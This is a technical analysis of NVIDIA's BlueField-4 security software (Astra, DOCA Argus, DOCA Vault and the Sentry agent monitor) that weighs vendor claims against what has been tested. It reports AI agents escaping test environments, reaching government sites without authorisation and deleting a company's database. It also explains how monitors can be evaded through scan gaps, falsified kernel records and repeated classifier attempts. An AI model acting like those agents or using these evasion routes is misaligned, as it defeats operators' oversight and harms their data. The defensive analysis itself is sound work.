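
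Lambda connects its bare-metal Vera Rubin servers with InfiniBand, an alternative to Ethernet. NVIDIA presents Astra mainly as a feature for its Spectrum-X Ethernet products, so a company with an InfiniBand cluster would also have to ask which of Astra's protections apply.

### What NVIDIA specifies and what anyone has tested

Nearly everything public about Astra's security comes from NVIDIA. The company specifies the bandwidths, the dedicated connections and how the cards divide the work. It also specifies that a tenant cannot bypass or alter the policy, which is much harder to verify than a bandwidth.

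It is also unclear how much of Astra customers can use. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet lists Astra for "select" Rubin platforms and refers readers to the DOCA release notes for feature availability. *Changes and New Features*, the change list for DOCA 3.5, has entries for BlueField-3 firmware but mentions neither BlueField-4 nor Astra. The published requirements for a zero-trust deployment with DPF list only BlueField-3. NVIDIA may document Astra elsewhere, so these omissions do not show that it is unavailable.

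The hardware is in use. NVIDIA reports Vera Rubin racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 1 June that it was the first AI cloud company to have a fully validated rack in operation. Its director of product, Harshdeep Banwait, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that validation involved making sure the processors, network adapters and BlueField-4 cards functioned together as a system. Astra needs this to work, but it is little evidence of whether a hostile tenant could get around Astra. According to the same article, CoreWeave uses BlueField-4 to serve several tenants, which is some evidence that the company trusts the card for this purpose.

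The older card is better documented. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN DPU Service* (2026) is a guide to a laboratory set-up of four bare-metal servers, each with one BlueField-3. The cards route traffic for two networks, RED and BLUE, and keep them apart. The guide includes tests of traffic within a network and of the isolation between RED and BLUE. Anyone with the equipment can repeat the procedure, which makes it more useful than a marketing claim. But blocking ordinary traffic is much easier than withstanding an attack by someone with full control of the host, and the set-up does not include Astra's control of separate back-end adapters.

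Other companies use zero-trust mode on BlueField cards. Netris configures it through DOCA, and Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot* describes software that puts a BlueField-3 into the mode when it first sets up a server. This suggests the mode is practical to deploy, though both companies sell products that depend on it.

No independent test of Astra's tenant isolation appears to be public. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium of how compromised infrastructure could affect an AI model without traditional security tools detecting it. The demonstration supports protecting the layer beneath the host's operating system, but it is not an independent assessment of NVIDIA's products because NVIDIA took part. In a direct test of Astra, researchers with full control of one tray would try to reach another tenant's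 tray, change the adapters' settings, or keep access to the adapters after the operator had reassigned the server.

Tenant B can do little to check the protection. The BlueField-4 supports attestation, and DOCA 3.5 lets a host with a BlueField-3 request it over the PCIe link. But B would still have to trust that the operator installed the right rules, including those on the adapters in A's server, which B cannot query.

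## DOCA Argus and DOCA Vault: watching a host's memory and filtering its files

A card that filters packets can identify where a connection goes, but usually not which program on the host opened it. If a company lets its AI server query the customer database, an intruder's program on that server can send the same query as the approved application, and the card will pass both. NVIDIA offers two pieces of DOCA software that distinguish between programs. DOCA Argus runs on a BlueField card and reads the host's memory to identify the programs running there. It only observes and reports, so it is an out-of-band control. DOCA Vault, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May, controls which files each program may open. It sits in the path of file requests and can refuse them.

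### Rebuilding a list of programs from raw memory

Argus relies on memory introspection, which means reading a running host's memory from outside and reconstructing what its operating system is doing. It copies the operating system's own records through direct memory access (DMA), the method network cards routinely use to move packets into and out of a server's memory without involving the main processors. NVIDIA's version, which Argus uses, moves data between host and card without intermediate copies, as *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) explains. Interpreting the records is harder than copying them, because the card receives only bytes.

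Suppose an intruder breaks into a container on an AI server and starts a reverse shell, a command line that the intruder operates through a connection the server itself opened. Going by NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* and the way memory introspection generally works, detection would go roughly like this:

1. Argus identifies the version of the host's Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads a map for that version. The map shows where the kernel keeps its records and where each field sits within a record.
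2. Argus copies the record of a running process, which holds its name, its number and the addresses of related records. These are virtual addresses, which the host's processors convert to physical locations using tables in memory. The software on the card has to do this conversion itself.
3. It follows the addresses from record to record until it has a list of processes, with their open files and network connections.
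4. One process takes its typed input from a remote connection, which matches the rule for a reverse shell.
5. Argus issues a high-severity alert with details of the process and the connection. Other software, including NVIDIA's agent monitor Sentry, can act on what Argus reports.

The map has to match the kernel exactly. If an update moves a field by eight bytes, the card may read part of an address as a process number. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* told operators to regenerate the map files whenever they updated the kernel. Argus now generates a missing map automatically, but then takes longer to start. It monitors only Linux hosts, and NVIDIA has tested it with only one hypervisor, KVM.

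Argus also computes a SHA-256 hash of each running program and library and compares it with a list of approved versions. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the program or library changes. A program that was not in the original container image triggers an alert. This suits AI services because companies often start them as many identical copies of one image.

But much AI software consists of Python scripts. To run one, the kernel starts the Python interpreter, whose hash is the same whatever the script does. Argus can also compare a program's location and command-line arguments with what the operator expects. This helps if an intruder starts the interpreter in an unusual way, but much less if planted text causes an approved agent to misuse its normal tools.

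### The older monitors behind Argus

The idea is more than twenty years old. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) described a monitor on a separate processor that looked for rootkits, software that alters an operating system to hide an intruder. According to *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016), Copilot used DMA to read the host's memory, hashed the parts of the kernel that should never change, and reported any difference to a second machine. Petroni and colleagues found that it detected 12 real rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the host by less than 1 percent.

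Copilot's task was simpler than Argus's in one respect, because the kernel code it checked should stay the same while a machine runs, so any change is suspicious. The list of processes that Argus checks changes all the time, so Argus has to determine which changes are suspicious.

NVIDIA's App Shield library brought this kind of monitoring to BlueField cards. It uses DMA to read the host's memory and, according to NVIDIA, returns lists of processes, kernel modules and connections. NVIDIA also supplies an example program that hashes the read-only memory of a chosen process, checks it again at intervals and reports pass or fail. Argus appears to build on App Shield, since the instructions in its guide still use App Shield's tool to make the map files.

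### Records that the host writes

Running on the card protects Argus's code and rules from an intruder on the host. It does not protect the records that Argus reads, because the host's operating system writes them. An intruder who controls that system can falsify the records, so the card can copy every byte accurately and still reconstruct a false picture. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* considers a correct view of memory "practically guaranteed" with DMA, but it also discusses ways to hide from monitors that use it.

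A card reading through DMA can misread memory even on a host that has not been compromised. When one part of a kernel changes a shared list, it takes a lock that makes other parts wait until the list is consistent again. The card cannot take these locks, so it may follow an address to a record that the kernel has just deleted. It then has to discard the result or read again.

Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) monitored firmware differently, by changing the code on the main processor so that it sends information about its behaviour to a separate monitoring processor. This narrows the "semantic gap" between raw data and their meaning, and the monitor does not have to infer what happened between two readings. But it requires modifying the monitored software, and a cloud company cannot modify a bare-metal tenant's operating system.

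### Events between two readings

Argus scans memory at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two scans. If the time between scans is *T*, and a process starts at a random moment and lasts for a shorter time *d*, the chance that a scan catches it is *d/T*. Argus would catch a 50-millisecond process 5 percent of the time with one scan a second, and 50 percent of the time with ten.

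The chance of catching an intruder rises with each such process they run. An intruder who runs 14 at unrelated moments has about a 51 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A reverse shell that stays open for ten minutes would appear in hundreds of readings. An attack that needs only one quick command is the hardest to detect.

NVIDIA does not appear to publish the interval. Its guide describes a setting for the delay between scans, in units down to the millisecond, but gives no default or recommended value, though the configuration file that comes with the software may contain one. The guide also doesn't state how long a scan takes, which adds to the interval. If the delay were one second and a scan took half a second, *T* would be 1.5 seconds and the chance of catching the 50-millisecond process would fall to about 3 percent. The guide does give intervals for reports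 on graphics processors, such as one set of performance figures a second, but readers can't infer from these how often Argus looks for new processes.

Some short events leave traces that Argus can find. It can recover commands from the history that Bash, a common command-line shell, keeps in memory, and it raises an alert if someone clears or disables that history. It supports no other shell. Operators limit how many processes, threads and open files Argus tracks. On a busy server, anything beyond those limits may go unmonitored, although Argus reports when it reaches one.

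### "Up to 1,000x faster"

NVIDIA's main performance claim for Argus, made at its launch in spring 2025, is that detection is "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions". NVIDIA's May 2026 announcement changed the comparison to "existing agentless runtime solutions", and an NVIDIA technical post compares Argus with "software-only agentless approaches". In all three, NVIDIA names no competing product, gives no time in seconds and describes no test that others could repeat. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DOCA Argus Enhances AI Security with Real Time Threat Detection* repeats the figure and attributes it to NVIDIA. There seems to be no published test behind the figure.

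The choice of baseline matters greatly, because "agentless" describes any product that installs no software on the host. *Detect vulnerabilities in minutes with Agentless Scanning for Cloud Security Management* (Chaudhuri, 2024) presents one such scanner, from the monitoring company Datadog. A memory monitor could plausibly achieve a thousandth of five minutes, or 0.3 seconds, but the comparison would mean little because Datadog's scanner looks for security weaknesses that an attacker might use later. Copilot also needed no software on the host. A thousandth of its 30 seconds is 30 milliseconds, and Argus could guarantee that only by reading memory more than 33 times a second.

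NVIDIA's claim excludes ordinary security agents that run on the host, but a buyer would learn more from a comparison with them. The kernel can notify such an agent each time a process starts, so the agent can catch even the shortest-lived processes until an intruder disables it.

In the launch post, NVIDIA also promises that Argus eliminates false positives, which is hard to believe. NVIDIA's own guide lists an alert for when a program closes a file it had opened for writing, because the contents might have changed. Healthy programs do this constantly. Another alert is for long-lasting connections, which are normal in a training job that runs for days. Operators can adjust the threshold for connections and switch off types of event, but that leaves them to remove the false positives themselves.

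### Who gives the card permission to read

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a deployment guide for bare-metal servers, claims that Argus needs no configuration and no active participation from the host. However, NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* requires the operator of a bare-metal server to turn off or put in passthrough mode its input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which can restrict the memory that each device reaches. Either setting generally lets the host's devices reach all of its memory.

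Both are boot settings of the host's operating system, which a tenant with full administrative rights controls. Argus is therefore less independent of the host's administrator than the rules in the card's embedded switch. However, Argus reports an error when it cannot identify the host's operating system or collect data, and an operator could respond by cutting the server off from the network.

Opening the host's memory to the BlueField card adds security risks. With the IOMMU off or in passthrough, a fault or an intruder in another device can do more damage. The card also becomes a more attractive target, because anyone who takes it over may be able to read the host's memory. A cloud provider that runs Argus deliberately installs a mechanism for reading customers' memory, while AWS promises its Nitro customers that no such mechanism exists.

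Argus can report the commands that users type into Bash and the arguments programs are started with, and people put passwords and customers' names in both. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus*, the software's download page, nevertheless says that Argus does not violate privacy because it extracts information "from kernel structures only".

### Memory that the card cannot decrypt

A customer who objects to this can rent a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and protects against the host's administrator. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, uses keys that the hypervisor never has (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026), and hardware checks detect tampering. A BlueField card does not have the keys either, so a DMA read of a process record in this memory would at best return encrypted bytes, in which Argus could not find a name or an address. NVIDIA's guide lists virtual machines among the systems that Argus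 monitors but does not mention confidential ones.

The encryption is meant to stop anyone from reading the memory from outside, which is how Argus reads it, so a better map or a faster scan would not help. The card can still filter the machine's network traffic, but the operator can no longer see individual programs.

Researchers have proposed moving the monitor inside the encrypted machine. SEV-SNP allows this because, as *SoK* (2025) describes, the owner of a virtual machine can divide its memory among four privilege levels that the hardware keeps apart. A monitor at the most privileged level could inspect an operating system at a lower one, and the operating system could not alter the monitor. *PS-UIE* (2026) proposes privilege-separated integrity checks for the programs in a confidential virtual machine, and cites a 2025 project, VMPL-KMI, that protects kernel modules. (Airlock, another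 design, uses a confidential virtual machine as the enforcement point itself.)

Unlike Argus, an internal monitor serves tenants, who can use it to check their own machines without exposing them to the cloud company. It does little for a cloud company that suspects a tenant, because the tenant decides what runs inside the machine. Tenants also have to verify that the monitor is present. According to *SoK*, an attestation report's measurement of the machine's initial state typically covers only the virtual firmware that starts the machine, so a valid report may prove nothing about software that loads later.

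### Vault's check on each file request

Vault can refuse access because the host has to ask the card for its files. The card connects to the company's file servers and presents their contents to the host as a local file system, through a standard interface called virtio-fs. NVIDIA's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide* explains that the host uses its ordinary virtio-fs driver and stays isolated from the networked file system on the card. NVIDIA says the card can apply "any logic" to a request before passing it on.

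Suppose a training job may read a file of customer records, and an intruder on the same server starts another program to copy it:

1. The intruder's program asks the host's operating system to open the file, and the operating system sends the request to the card.
2. Vault uses data from Argus to identify the process behind the request.
3. It compares the process, the file and the action (open, read or write) with the operator's policy.
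4. The policy allows only the training job to open this file, so Vault refuses and the file server never receives the request.

Policies can also restrict which programs run and prevent programs from creating files. An ordinary network rule could not distinguish between the two programs in this example, because both run on a server that is allowed to reach the storage.

NVIDIA says Vault keeps enforcing its policy even if the host's operating system is compromised. This claim is most convincing for rules that apply to the whole server. If no program on the server may open the payroll files, Vault can refuse every request for them, whichever program makes it. The rule about customer records is weaker because Vault can apply it only if the request is identified as coming from the training job, and Argus identifies the job from data that a compromised operating system can falsify. An intruder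 may then be able to obtain any file that some program on the server is allowed to read. The training job also has to hold the customer records in the host's memory while it uses them, and an intruder with full control of the host can read them there without going through Vault.

Vault has to allow or refuse each request immediately, while Argus reads memory at intervals, so a process that started after the last scan will not be in Argus's list. NVIDIA does not explain in its post whether a file request triggers a new reading, or what Vault does about a process it cannot identify. Refusing its requests would be safer, but might interrupt legitimate programs that have just started.

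NVIDIA advertises file enforcement at up to 800 gigabits per second, the speed of BlueField-4's network connection. The number of decisions per second would be more informative. At that speed, a program reading a megabyte at a time makes about 100,000 requests a second, while one reading 4 kilobytes at a time makes more than 24 million. Vault's workload depends on whether it checks every read or reuses the decision it made when the program opened the file.

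### Data that do not arrive as files

Vault depends on virtio-fs, so it can check only files. Many companies keep their data in object storage, which programs usually reach through S3, an interface that Amazon introduced and other suppliers adopted. A program using S3 sends a web request for a named object instead of opening a file, so the host sends no virtio-fs request for Vault to check. NVIDIA's description of Vault is consistent with this, since it specifies "file-based" storage.

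MinIO, which sells S3-compatible storage, is on NVIDIA's list of companies building on the new platform. In its announcement, MinIO (2026) writes that its AIStor product "is working to extend that enforcement to the S3 object layer". This is a plan, so Vault may not yet protect data in a MinIO store. MinIO also writes that companies' AI workloads operate at the object layer. It has a commercial interest in this claim, but if the claim is even partly right, Vault misses much of the data that AI agents use.

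An operator can partly close the gap with a network rule that blocks the server's route to the object store, so programs must use the files Vault controls. This works only if the company also keeps the data as files. If the agents need S3, the operator has to open the route, and the card's network rule can then allow or refuse connections to the store but cannot apply Vault's permissions to each object. Vault's permissions also don't cover drives inside the server unless the host reaches them through the card.

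## NVIDIA Sentry: monitoring and stopping AI agents from a BlueField-4 card

NVIDIA Sentry is security software on the BlueField-4 card. It inspects the web requests that AI agents send and can cut off an agent that breaks the operator's policy. Agents do much of their work through these requests, which DOCA Vault does not check. An agent sends one request to a language model to get its next step, and others to databases, code repositories and other services to carry out that step. Sentry gets information about the host from Argus.

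NVIDIA introduced Sentry after a summer in which several AI companies reported that agents had escaped from test environments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026), OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to several US government websites and to an Australian portal for health and social payments. In other incidents, agents set up message boards or uploaded users' data without permission. The article also cites an Axios report that leading AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of such incidents, most of them in testing.

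NVIDIA (2026) attributes the escapes to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than any single new capability. It compares the remedy to a web browser, which treats the code in a web page as untrusted and confines each page so that it cannot harm the rest of the computer. The comparison is a good argument for confining agents, but it does not support putting the control on a separate card, because a browser's sandbox is software on the user's own machine.

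On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines Sentry with OpenShell, open-source software that confines agents on the host. On 21 October, it announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a design for a whole installation in which Vera Rubin systems run the models, Vera processors run the agents and BlueField-4 cards run Sentry. Companies can adopt parts of the platform separately, but Sentry requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

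### One request from an agent to its model

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its billing software. A test has failed, and the agent sends the error message and some of the code to a language model on another server. Going by NVIDIA's *OpenShell* and an October post by NVIDIA (2026), the request would travel roughly like this:

1. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the host's kernel limits access to files and networks. The limits also cover any program that the agent writes or starts. To reach the network, the agent has to go through a supervisor, a separate program on the host.
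2. The supervisor checks the request against a policy that forbids everything it does not expressly allow. The agent itself does not have the real key to the model service. The supervisor inserts the key once the request has passed.
3. The request leaves the host and reaches the BlueField-4, which is the server's only path to the model.
4. DOCA Tower, a proxy on the card, decrypts the request. A proxy receives traffic meant for another computer and passes it on. Tower is "transparent", so the agent's software addresses the model as usual. NVIDIA built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy.
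5. Tower evaluates the request with Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that takes facts about a request and returns a decision under the operator's rules. (It is not an AI agent.) One rule might let the billing agent use this model but not the legal department's.
6. Sentry compares the request with what Argus has found in the host's memory, such as running processes and file hashes. If the agent's container does not match the approved version, or includes software missing from its approved list of components, Sentry can enforce a rule against it even though the request itself looks normal.
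7. A specialised AI model may classify the text, looking for signs that the agent has drifted from its task.
8. Tower forwards the request or refuses it. After a serious breach, Sentry can quarantine the agent.

The checks on the card may run in a different order. The details about decryption, Open Policy Agent and classification come from an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA prints with the post, and NVIDIA warns that such summaries may be incomplete. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, from the German technology site Hardwareluxx, gives a similar account of how Sentry uses identity, policies and AI models, but it too describes NVIDIA's announcement rather than a test.

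Tower inspects traffic in both directions, including the model's answer to the agent. This is useful because the answer contains the agent's next action. If the answer is a command to delete a table of invoices, the card inspects the command before the agent receives it.

NVIDIA often calls Sentry "out-of-band", which is true of Argus but not of Tower, an inline control. In *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, Lockwood likewise distinguishes between notifying an outside security system and denying the request on the card.

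### What control of the path to the model covers

An operator who controls the path to the model can stop an agent by having the card block its requests. The agent's program on the host depends on the model for its plans, so without the model it cannot work out a next step.

An agent cut off from its model may still finish its current step. If it has already started a script that deletes old files every minute, the script will keep running without the model. The card can block the script's network traffic but not its work on the host's own disks. Ending the script generally takes software on the host, such as OpenShell, or a server restart. NVIDIA says in its October news release that Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. If an intruder controls the host, the quarantine is more reliable than the stop.

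In practice, the agent must also have no path around the card. The systems integrator WWT describes the BlueField-4 as the main point of enforcement because all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses one. That description doesn't cover traffic over NVLink or InfiniBand. If an agent managed to download a second, small model and run it on the host's own processors, it could also get plans from a source the card could not cut off. OpenShell's limits on downloads and processes would have to prevent this.

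Smaller machines may have the same gap from the start. NVIDIA extends the reference architecture to desktop systems such as the DGX Spark, which can run an agent and its model on the same machine. Requests between them do not have to cross a network card, so a buyer should ask whether such a machine has any protection beyond OpenShell.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

Tower applies fixed rules, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. An auditor can read the rules, and OpenShell includes a "policy prover" that uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a boundary the operator sets. If they do not, the prover gives an example of an action that would cross the boundary.

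For example, an operator may want to prevent agents from changing the billing database. The policy lets an agent only read the database, but also lets it use a backup service whose restore command can overwrite current records with old ones. The prover could report that command as a violation. But it checks only the permissions that somebody has described to it, so it would approve the policy if nobody had recorded that the backup service can overwrite data.

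A classifier handles requests that are hard to describe in a rule, such as a prompt suggesting that an agent has begun looking for a way around its restrictions. It estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the operator chooses the score at which to act. It will miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, and because harmful requests are rare, most alarms may be false.

Suppose agents make a million requests a day, ten of them harmful. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which only about ten are real. If every alarm triggers a quarantine, the company will stop a legitimate agent about 1,000 times a day. Most companies would rather raise the threshold or send the alarms to a person. A higher threshold would miss more harmful requests, and human review would give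 a harmful agent more time to act before it is stopped.

Quarantine does have one large advantage over simply refusing a request. An agent that receives a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. If the classifier misses 1 percent of harmful requests at random, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the first detected attempt leads to quarantine, the agent has to get through on its first try, and its chance is 1 percent. (A real classifier's errors are not random, since it may miss the same kind of wording every time. An agent that found such wording would get through repeatedly under either arrangement.)

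There is no published test of either kind of check on Sentry, but NVIDIA has tested the two together on OpenShell. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that "challenger" agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

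This result supports the principle that a fixed check should make the final decision, but it gives little idea of how reliable the AI reviewer is. The reviewer made one mistake in 416 decisions, or 0.24 percent, but the share of dangerous proposals it missed depends on how many of the 416 were dangerous. If only 20 asked for write access, it missed 5 percent of them. The article also describes the approved proposal as malformed, so OpenShell may have rejected it for that reason, and a well-formed proposal with the same permission might have got further.

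Classifiers may also have to run off the card. In a release of 1 December, NVIDIA reports that CrowdStrike, Cisco and four other security companies ran agent safety models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX platform than on existing systems. The Groq 3 LPX is separate from the BlueField-4. If Sentry relied on a classifier there, Sentry's decisions would depend on a second machine and its network connection to the card, and the operator would have to decide whether agents keep working when that machine fails.

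### A well-placed control can apply a bad rule

In its September news release, NVIDIA says the recent incidents followed one pattern, in which an agent got around application-layer security controls to complete its task. This description suggests that the controls were in the wrong place. But a control can also fail because its policy allows the harmful action, and moving the control to a card does not fix the policy.

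Tom's Hardware mentions an incident earlier in 2026 in which a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. The value of Sentry depends on which safeguards the company had, but the one-sentence account does not describe them.

The company may have forbidden the agent to delete data, but only through an instruction in its prompt or a check in a program that the agent could edit. If so, the control was in the wrong place. A rule in OpenShell's supervisor would have been harder to bypass, and a rule on a BlueField-4 harder still, provided that the command had to pass through the card.

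Or the agent may have had a credential that allowed it to delete the database, and no rule prohibited this. In that case the policy was too permissive, and Tower would have decrypted the command, found that the policy allowed it and passed it on. A more secure location would only have made the card more likely to apply this policy.

The remedies for a permissive policy are mostly cheap and need no special hardware. The company could have given the agent a read-only credential, kept a backup the agent could not reach, or required a person to confirm each deletion, as NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* does for every action that changes a system's state. OpenShell's supervisor can also let an agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same interface.

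NVIDIA attributes the incidents partly to ambiguous instructions, which are closer to a problem with the policy than with where it is enforced. Strict rules can also cause trouble, since NVIDIA says agents may stray from their tasks when they meet a blocked action, a bug or a missing tool, according to Help Net Security. An operator who blocks one route should therefore expect the agent to look for others, and needs rules for those too.

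Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry more modestly than its headline does, as a way to enforce predetermined boundaries and not as a universal off switch for AI. Sentry therefore still depends on someone setting those boundaries correctly.

### How much can leave in a millisecond

NVIDIA says repeatedly that Sentry can quarantine an agent "in milliseconds", but a fast network can carry a lot of data in that time. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* reproduces an announcement in which NVIDIA advertises enforcement at up to 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, 100 megabytes can leave in one millisecond, which is equivalent to 100,000 customer records of one kilobyte each.

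The amount of data that escapes is the speed of the connection multiplied by the total time it takes to detect the breach, decide what to do and block the traffic. The table gives this amount for a BlueField-4 at full speed and for a more ordinary 10-gigabit connection.

| Total delay | At 800 gigabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 megabytes | 1.25 megabytes |
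| 10 milliseconds | 1 gigabyte | 12.5 megabytes |
| Half a second | 50 gigabytes | 625 megabytes |
| 5 seconds | 500 gigabytes | 6.25 gigabytes |

These are upper limits, since one agent could rarely read and send data fast enough to fill the link. The longer delays are realistic, though. If Argus scanned memory once a second, a breach that only a memory scan could reveal would go unnoticed for half a second on average. NVIDIA also says that an integration with ServiceNow, a maker of business software, lets a company revoke an agent's access "within seconds", according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*.

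It therefore matters when NVIDIA starts timing. In its releases, NVIDIA promises to stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent "attempts" to cross its boundary, which suggests that the time includes detection. This is plausible when Tower recognises a forbidden destination in a request, but much less so when the evidence is a change in behaviour over several minutes.

Inline refusal avoids the problem because Tower holds each request until it has decided whether to allow it, so a refused request never leaves. This delays every legitimate request. A proxy can check the destination from the first lines of a request, but a classifier may need the whole text, in which case Tower would have to hold all of it. An operator can avoid this delay by running the classifier on a copy, but then the result comes after the original has left.

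Some harm happens too quickly for a quarantine that follows detection to prevent it. A password fits into one packet, and at 800 gigabits per second a 1,500-byte packet leaves in 15 nanoseconds. In the case of the deleted database, a quarantine a few milliseconds after the first deletion would have saved most of the tables if the agent removed them one by one over nine seconds. But if the agent sent a single command to remove everything, the database server could have carried it out after the card cut off the agent.

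Tower may not reach 800 gigabits per second on requests it decrypts. The nearest public measurement is *Doubling Envoy throughput on NVIDIA BlueField 3*, a test by the vendor Tetrate of Envoy, the proxy on which NVIDIA built Tower. Tetrate moved encryption to the older card's dedicated circuits, but routing and all request-level policy still ran as software on its 16 Arm cores. BlueField-4 has 64 cores and should be faster, but reading a request and evaluating rules still takes far more work than matching a packet header in the embedded switch. A lower speed would reduce how much data can escape through Tower each millisecond, but also how many agents one card can supervise.

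### Decrypted prompts and credentials on the card

A card that only filters packets handles mostly encrypted data, so an intruder on the card learns which computers are communicating and how much they send. Tower has to decrypt an agent's requests to apply detailed rules to them, so the same intruder could steal much more.

Prompts often contain the data an agent is working on, such as customer records, source code or internal email. They can also contain text from earlier steps, so one request may reveal hours of work. OpenShell hides credentials from the agent, but its supervisor inserts the real key on the host before the request reaches the card, so decrypting the request would probably expose the key to Tower as well. Tower would then hold the credentials of every agent on the server in one place.

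The method of decryption creates another valuable secret. To read an encrypted web connection, a proxy has to take the place of the computer at the far end. If the company runs the model itself, it can give the proxy the model server's own certificate and key. For outside services, companies usually make their machines trust a certificate authority of their own, which lets the proxy issue itself a certificate for any website. Anyone who stole that authority's key could impersonate any website to those machines. (It also makes the proxy visible. NVIDIA says that Sentry operates beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge", but an agent that examined such a certificate could see who had issued it.)

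An intruder on the card could also change the traffic. Tower passes the model's answers back to the agent, so someone who controlled Tower could replace "run the test again" with a command to copy the billing database to an address that the policy allows. The agent could not easily tell that the command had not come from the model. An attacker could direct every agent on the server this way without breaking into the host or the model.

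The card may keep some of this information for a long time. NVIDIA says BlueField holds data including policies, metadata and telemetry in its own memory, and Sentry keeps records of agents' activity for later investigation. If these records include the full text of prompts, they become an archive of the company's confidential data. To avoid this, an operator could store only each decision, its time and a hash of the text. An investigator could then confirm that a known prompt had passed through the card, but could not read an unknown one.

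Operators can reduce the other risks by decrypting traffic to the model but not to especially sensitive services, although the card can then identify only the destination of the traffic left encrypted. They can also use short-lived credentials. IBM says that HashiCorp Vault, which is unrelated to DOCA Vault, can issue these and integrates with OpenShell. A key that expires after five minutes is useless to someone who finds it in the previous day's records, but someone watching the card when the key is used could still exploit it before it expires.

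Amazon's Nitro cards also hold encryption keys, but they do not need to read a customer's web requests, and they cannot read data that a program encrypts before sending. An operator who uses Tower gives up this protection in order to apply rules to individual requests. That can be sensible for an agent with broad permissions, but the operator should then protect the card as carefully as a server that stores many passwords.

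### What supports NVIDIA's claims by December 2026

NVIDIA does not appear to have published a method for measuring Sentry's reaction time. A proper measurement would need defined start and end events, the number of agents the card is supervising and the time taken by the slowest reactions. No independent tests of Sentry or measured results from customers appear to be public either.

Several companies have shown interest in the platform. Scale AI, which supplies AI systems to businesses and governments, is "using" its reference design, according to a statement by chief executive Francis deSouza quoted in Help Net Security. But Biometric Update describes the company as still working toward an integration. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic is integrating OpenShell and BlueField with its Claude Managed Agents. The Spanish banks BBVA and Santander are "exploring" the reference architecture.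 NVIDIA's December release names ten companies that have adopted OpenShell, but OpenShell can run without Sentry, so the list is weak evidence of how many use the card. None of these companies has reported how often Sentry stopped an agent or how often it was wrong to do so.

Researchers could design a convincing test without much difficulty. They could place a marked file on a server, have an agent try to send it to a forbidden address, and record every packet at a network switch outside the card to measure how many bytes escaped and for how long. They could then repeat the test with the card under heavy load and with the host fully compromised. Running legitimate agents would show how often the card raises false alarms. Until someone publishes such results, the "milliseconds" figure is the seller's specification and has not been independently confirmed.

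### Independence from the agent, the host, the operator and NVIDIA

Sentry is independent of the workload if the agent has no credentials for the card or its management network. On a healthy host, OpenShell alone is already independent of the workload, because its supervisor runs outside the agent's sandbox. NVIDIA argues that with Sentry added, an agent would have to defeat two barriers. If each barrier fails once in 100 attempts, both would fail once in 10,000, but only if their failures are unrelated. An operator who loads the same mistaken policy into OpenShell and Tower would cause both barriers to fail together.

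The second barrier is most useful when an intruder controls the host. On its product page, NVIDIA claims that Sentry quarantines threats "even if the host is compromised". As with Vault, the claim is more credible for rules about the whole server than for rules about individual agents. The intruder can take the real credentials from OpenShell's supervisor and send requests in another agent's name, and Argus may not detect this. If Sentry cannot identify which agent is responsible, the safe response is to quarantine all of them.

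Sentry is not independent of the operator, who writes its policy and can read the traffic it decrypts. Most companies would expect this of a tool for supervising their own agents, but it means Sentry offers no protection from an operator who wants an agent to do harm. In a related criticism, Tom's Hardware says the platform does not address people who deliberately use powerful AI tools for attacks.

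Sentry is not independent of the hardware vendor either. NVIDIA writes both Sentry and the card's firmware, and Hardwareluxx points out that it also supplies the hardware being supervised. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* warns that if companies adopt OpenShell as their standard, NVIDIA will control the boundary around agents that use other companies' models, since coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run inside it unmodified. Tom's Hardware adds that NVIDIA has a commercial reason to present AI safety as an engineering problem, because a halt in AI development would probably reduce its sales.

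Much of the software, including OpenShell, Envoy and Open Policy Agent, is open source, so other companies can inspect it or run it elsewhere. Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes a comparable proxy for agent traffic on Marvell's own cards. This makes customers less dependent on NVIDIA for policy, but those using BlueField still have to trust the NVIDIA firmware beneath the software.

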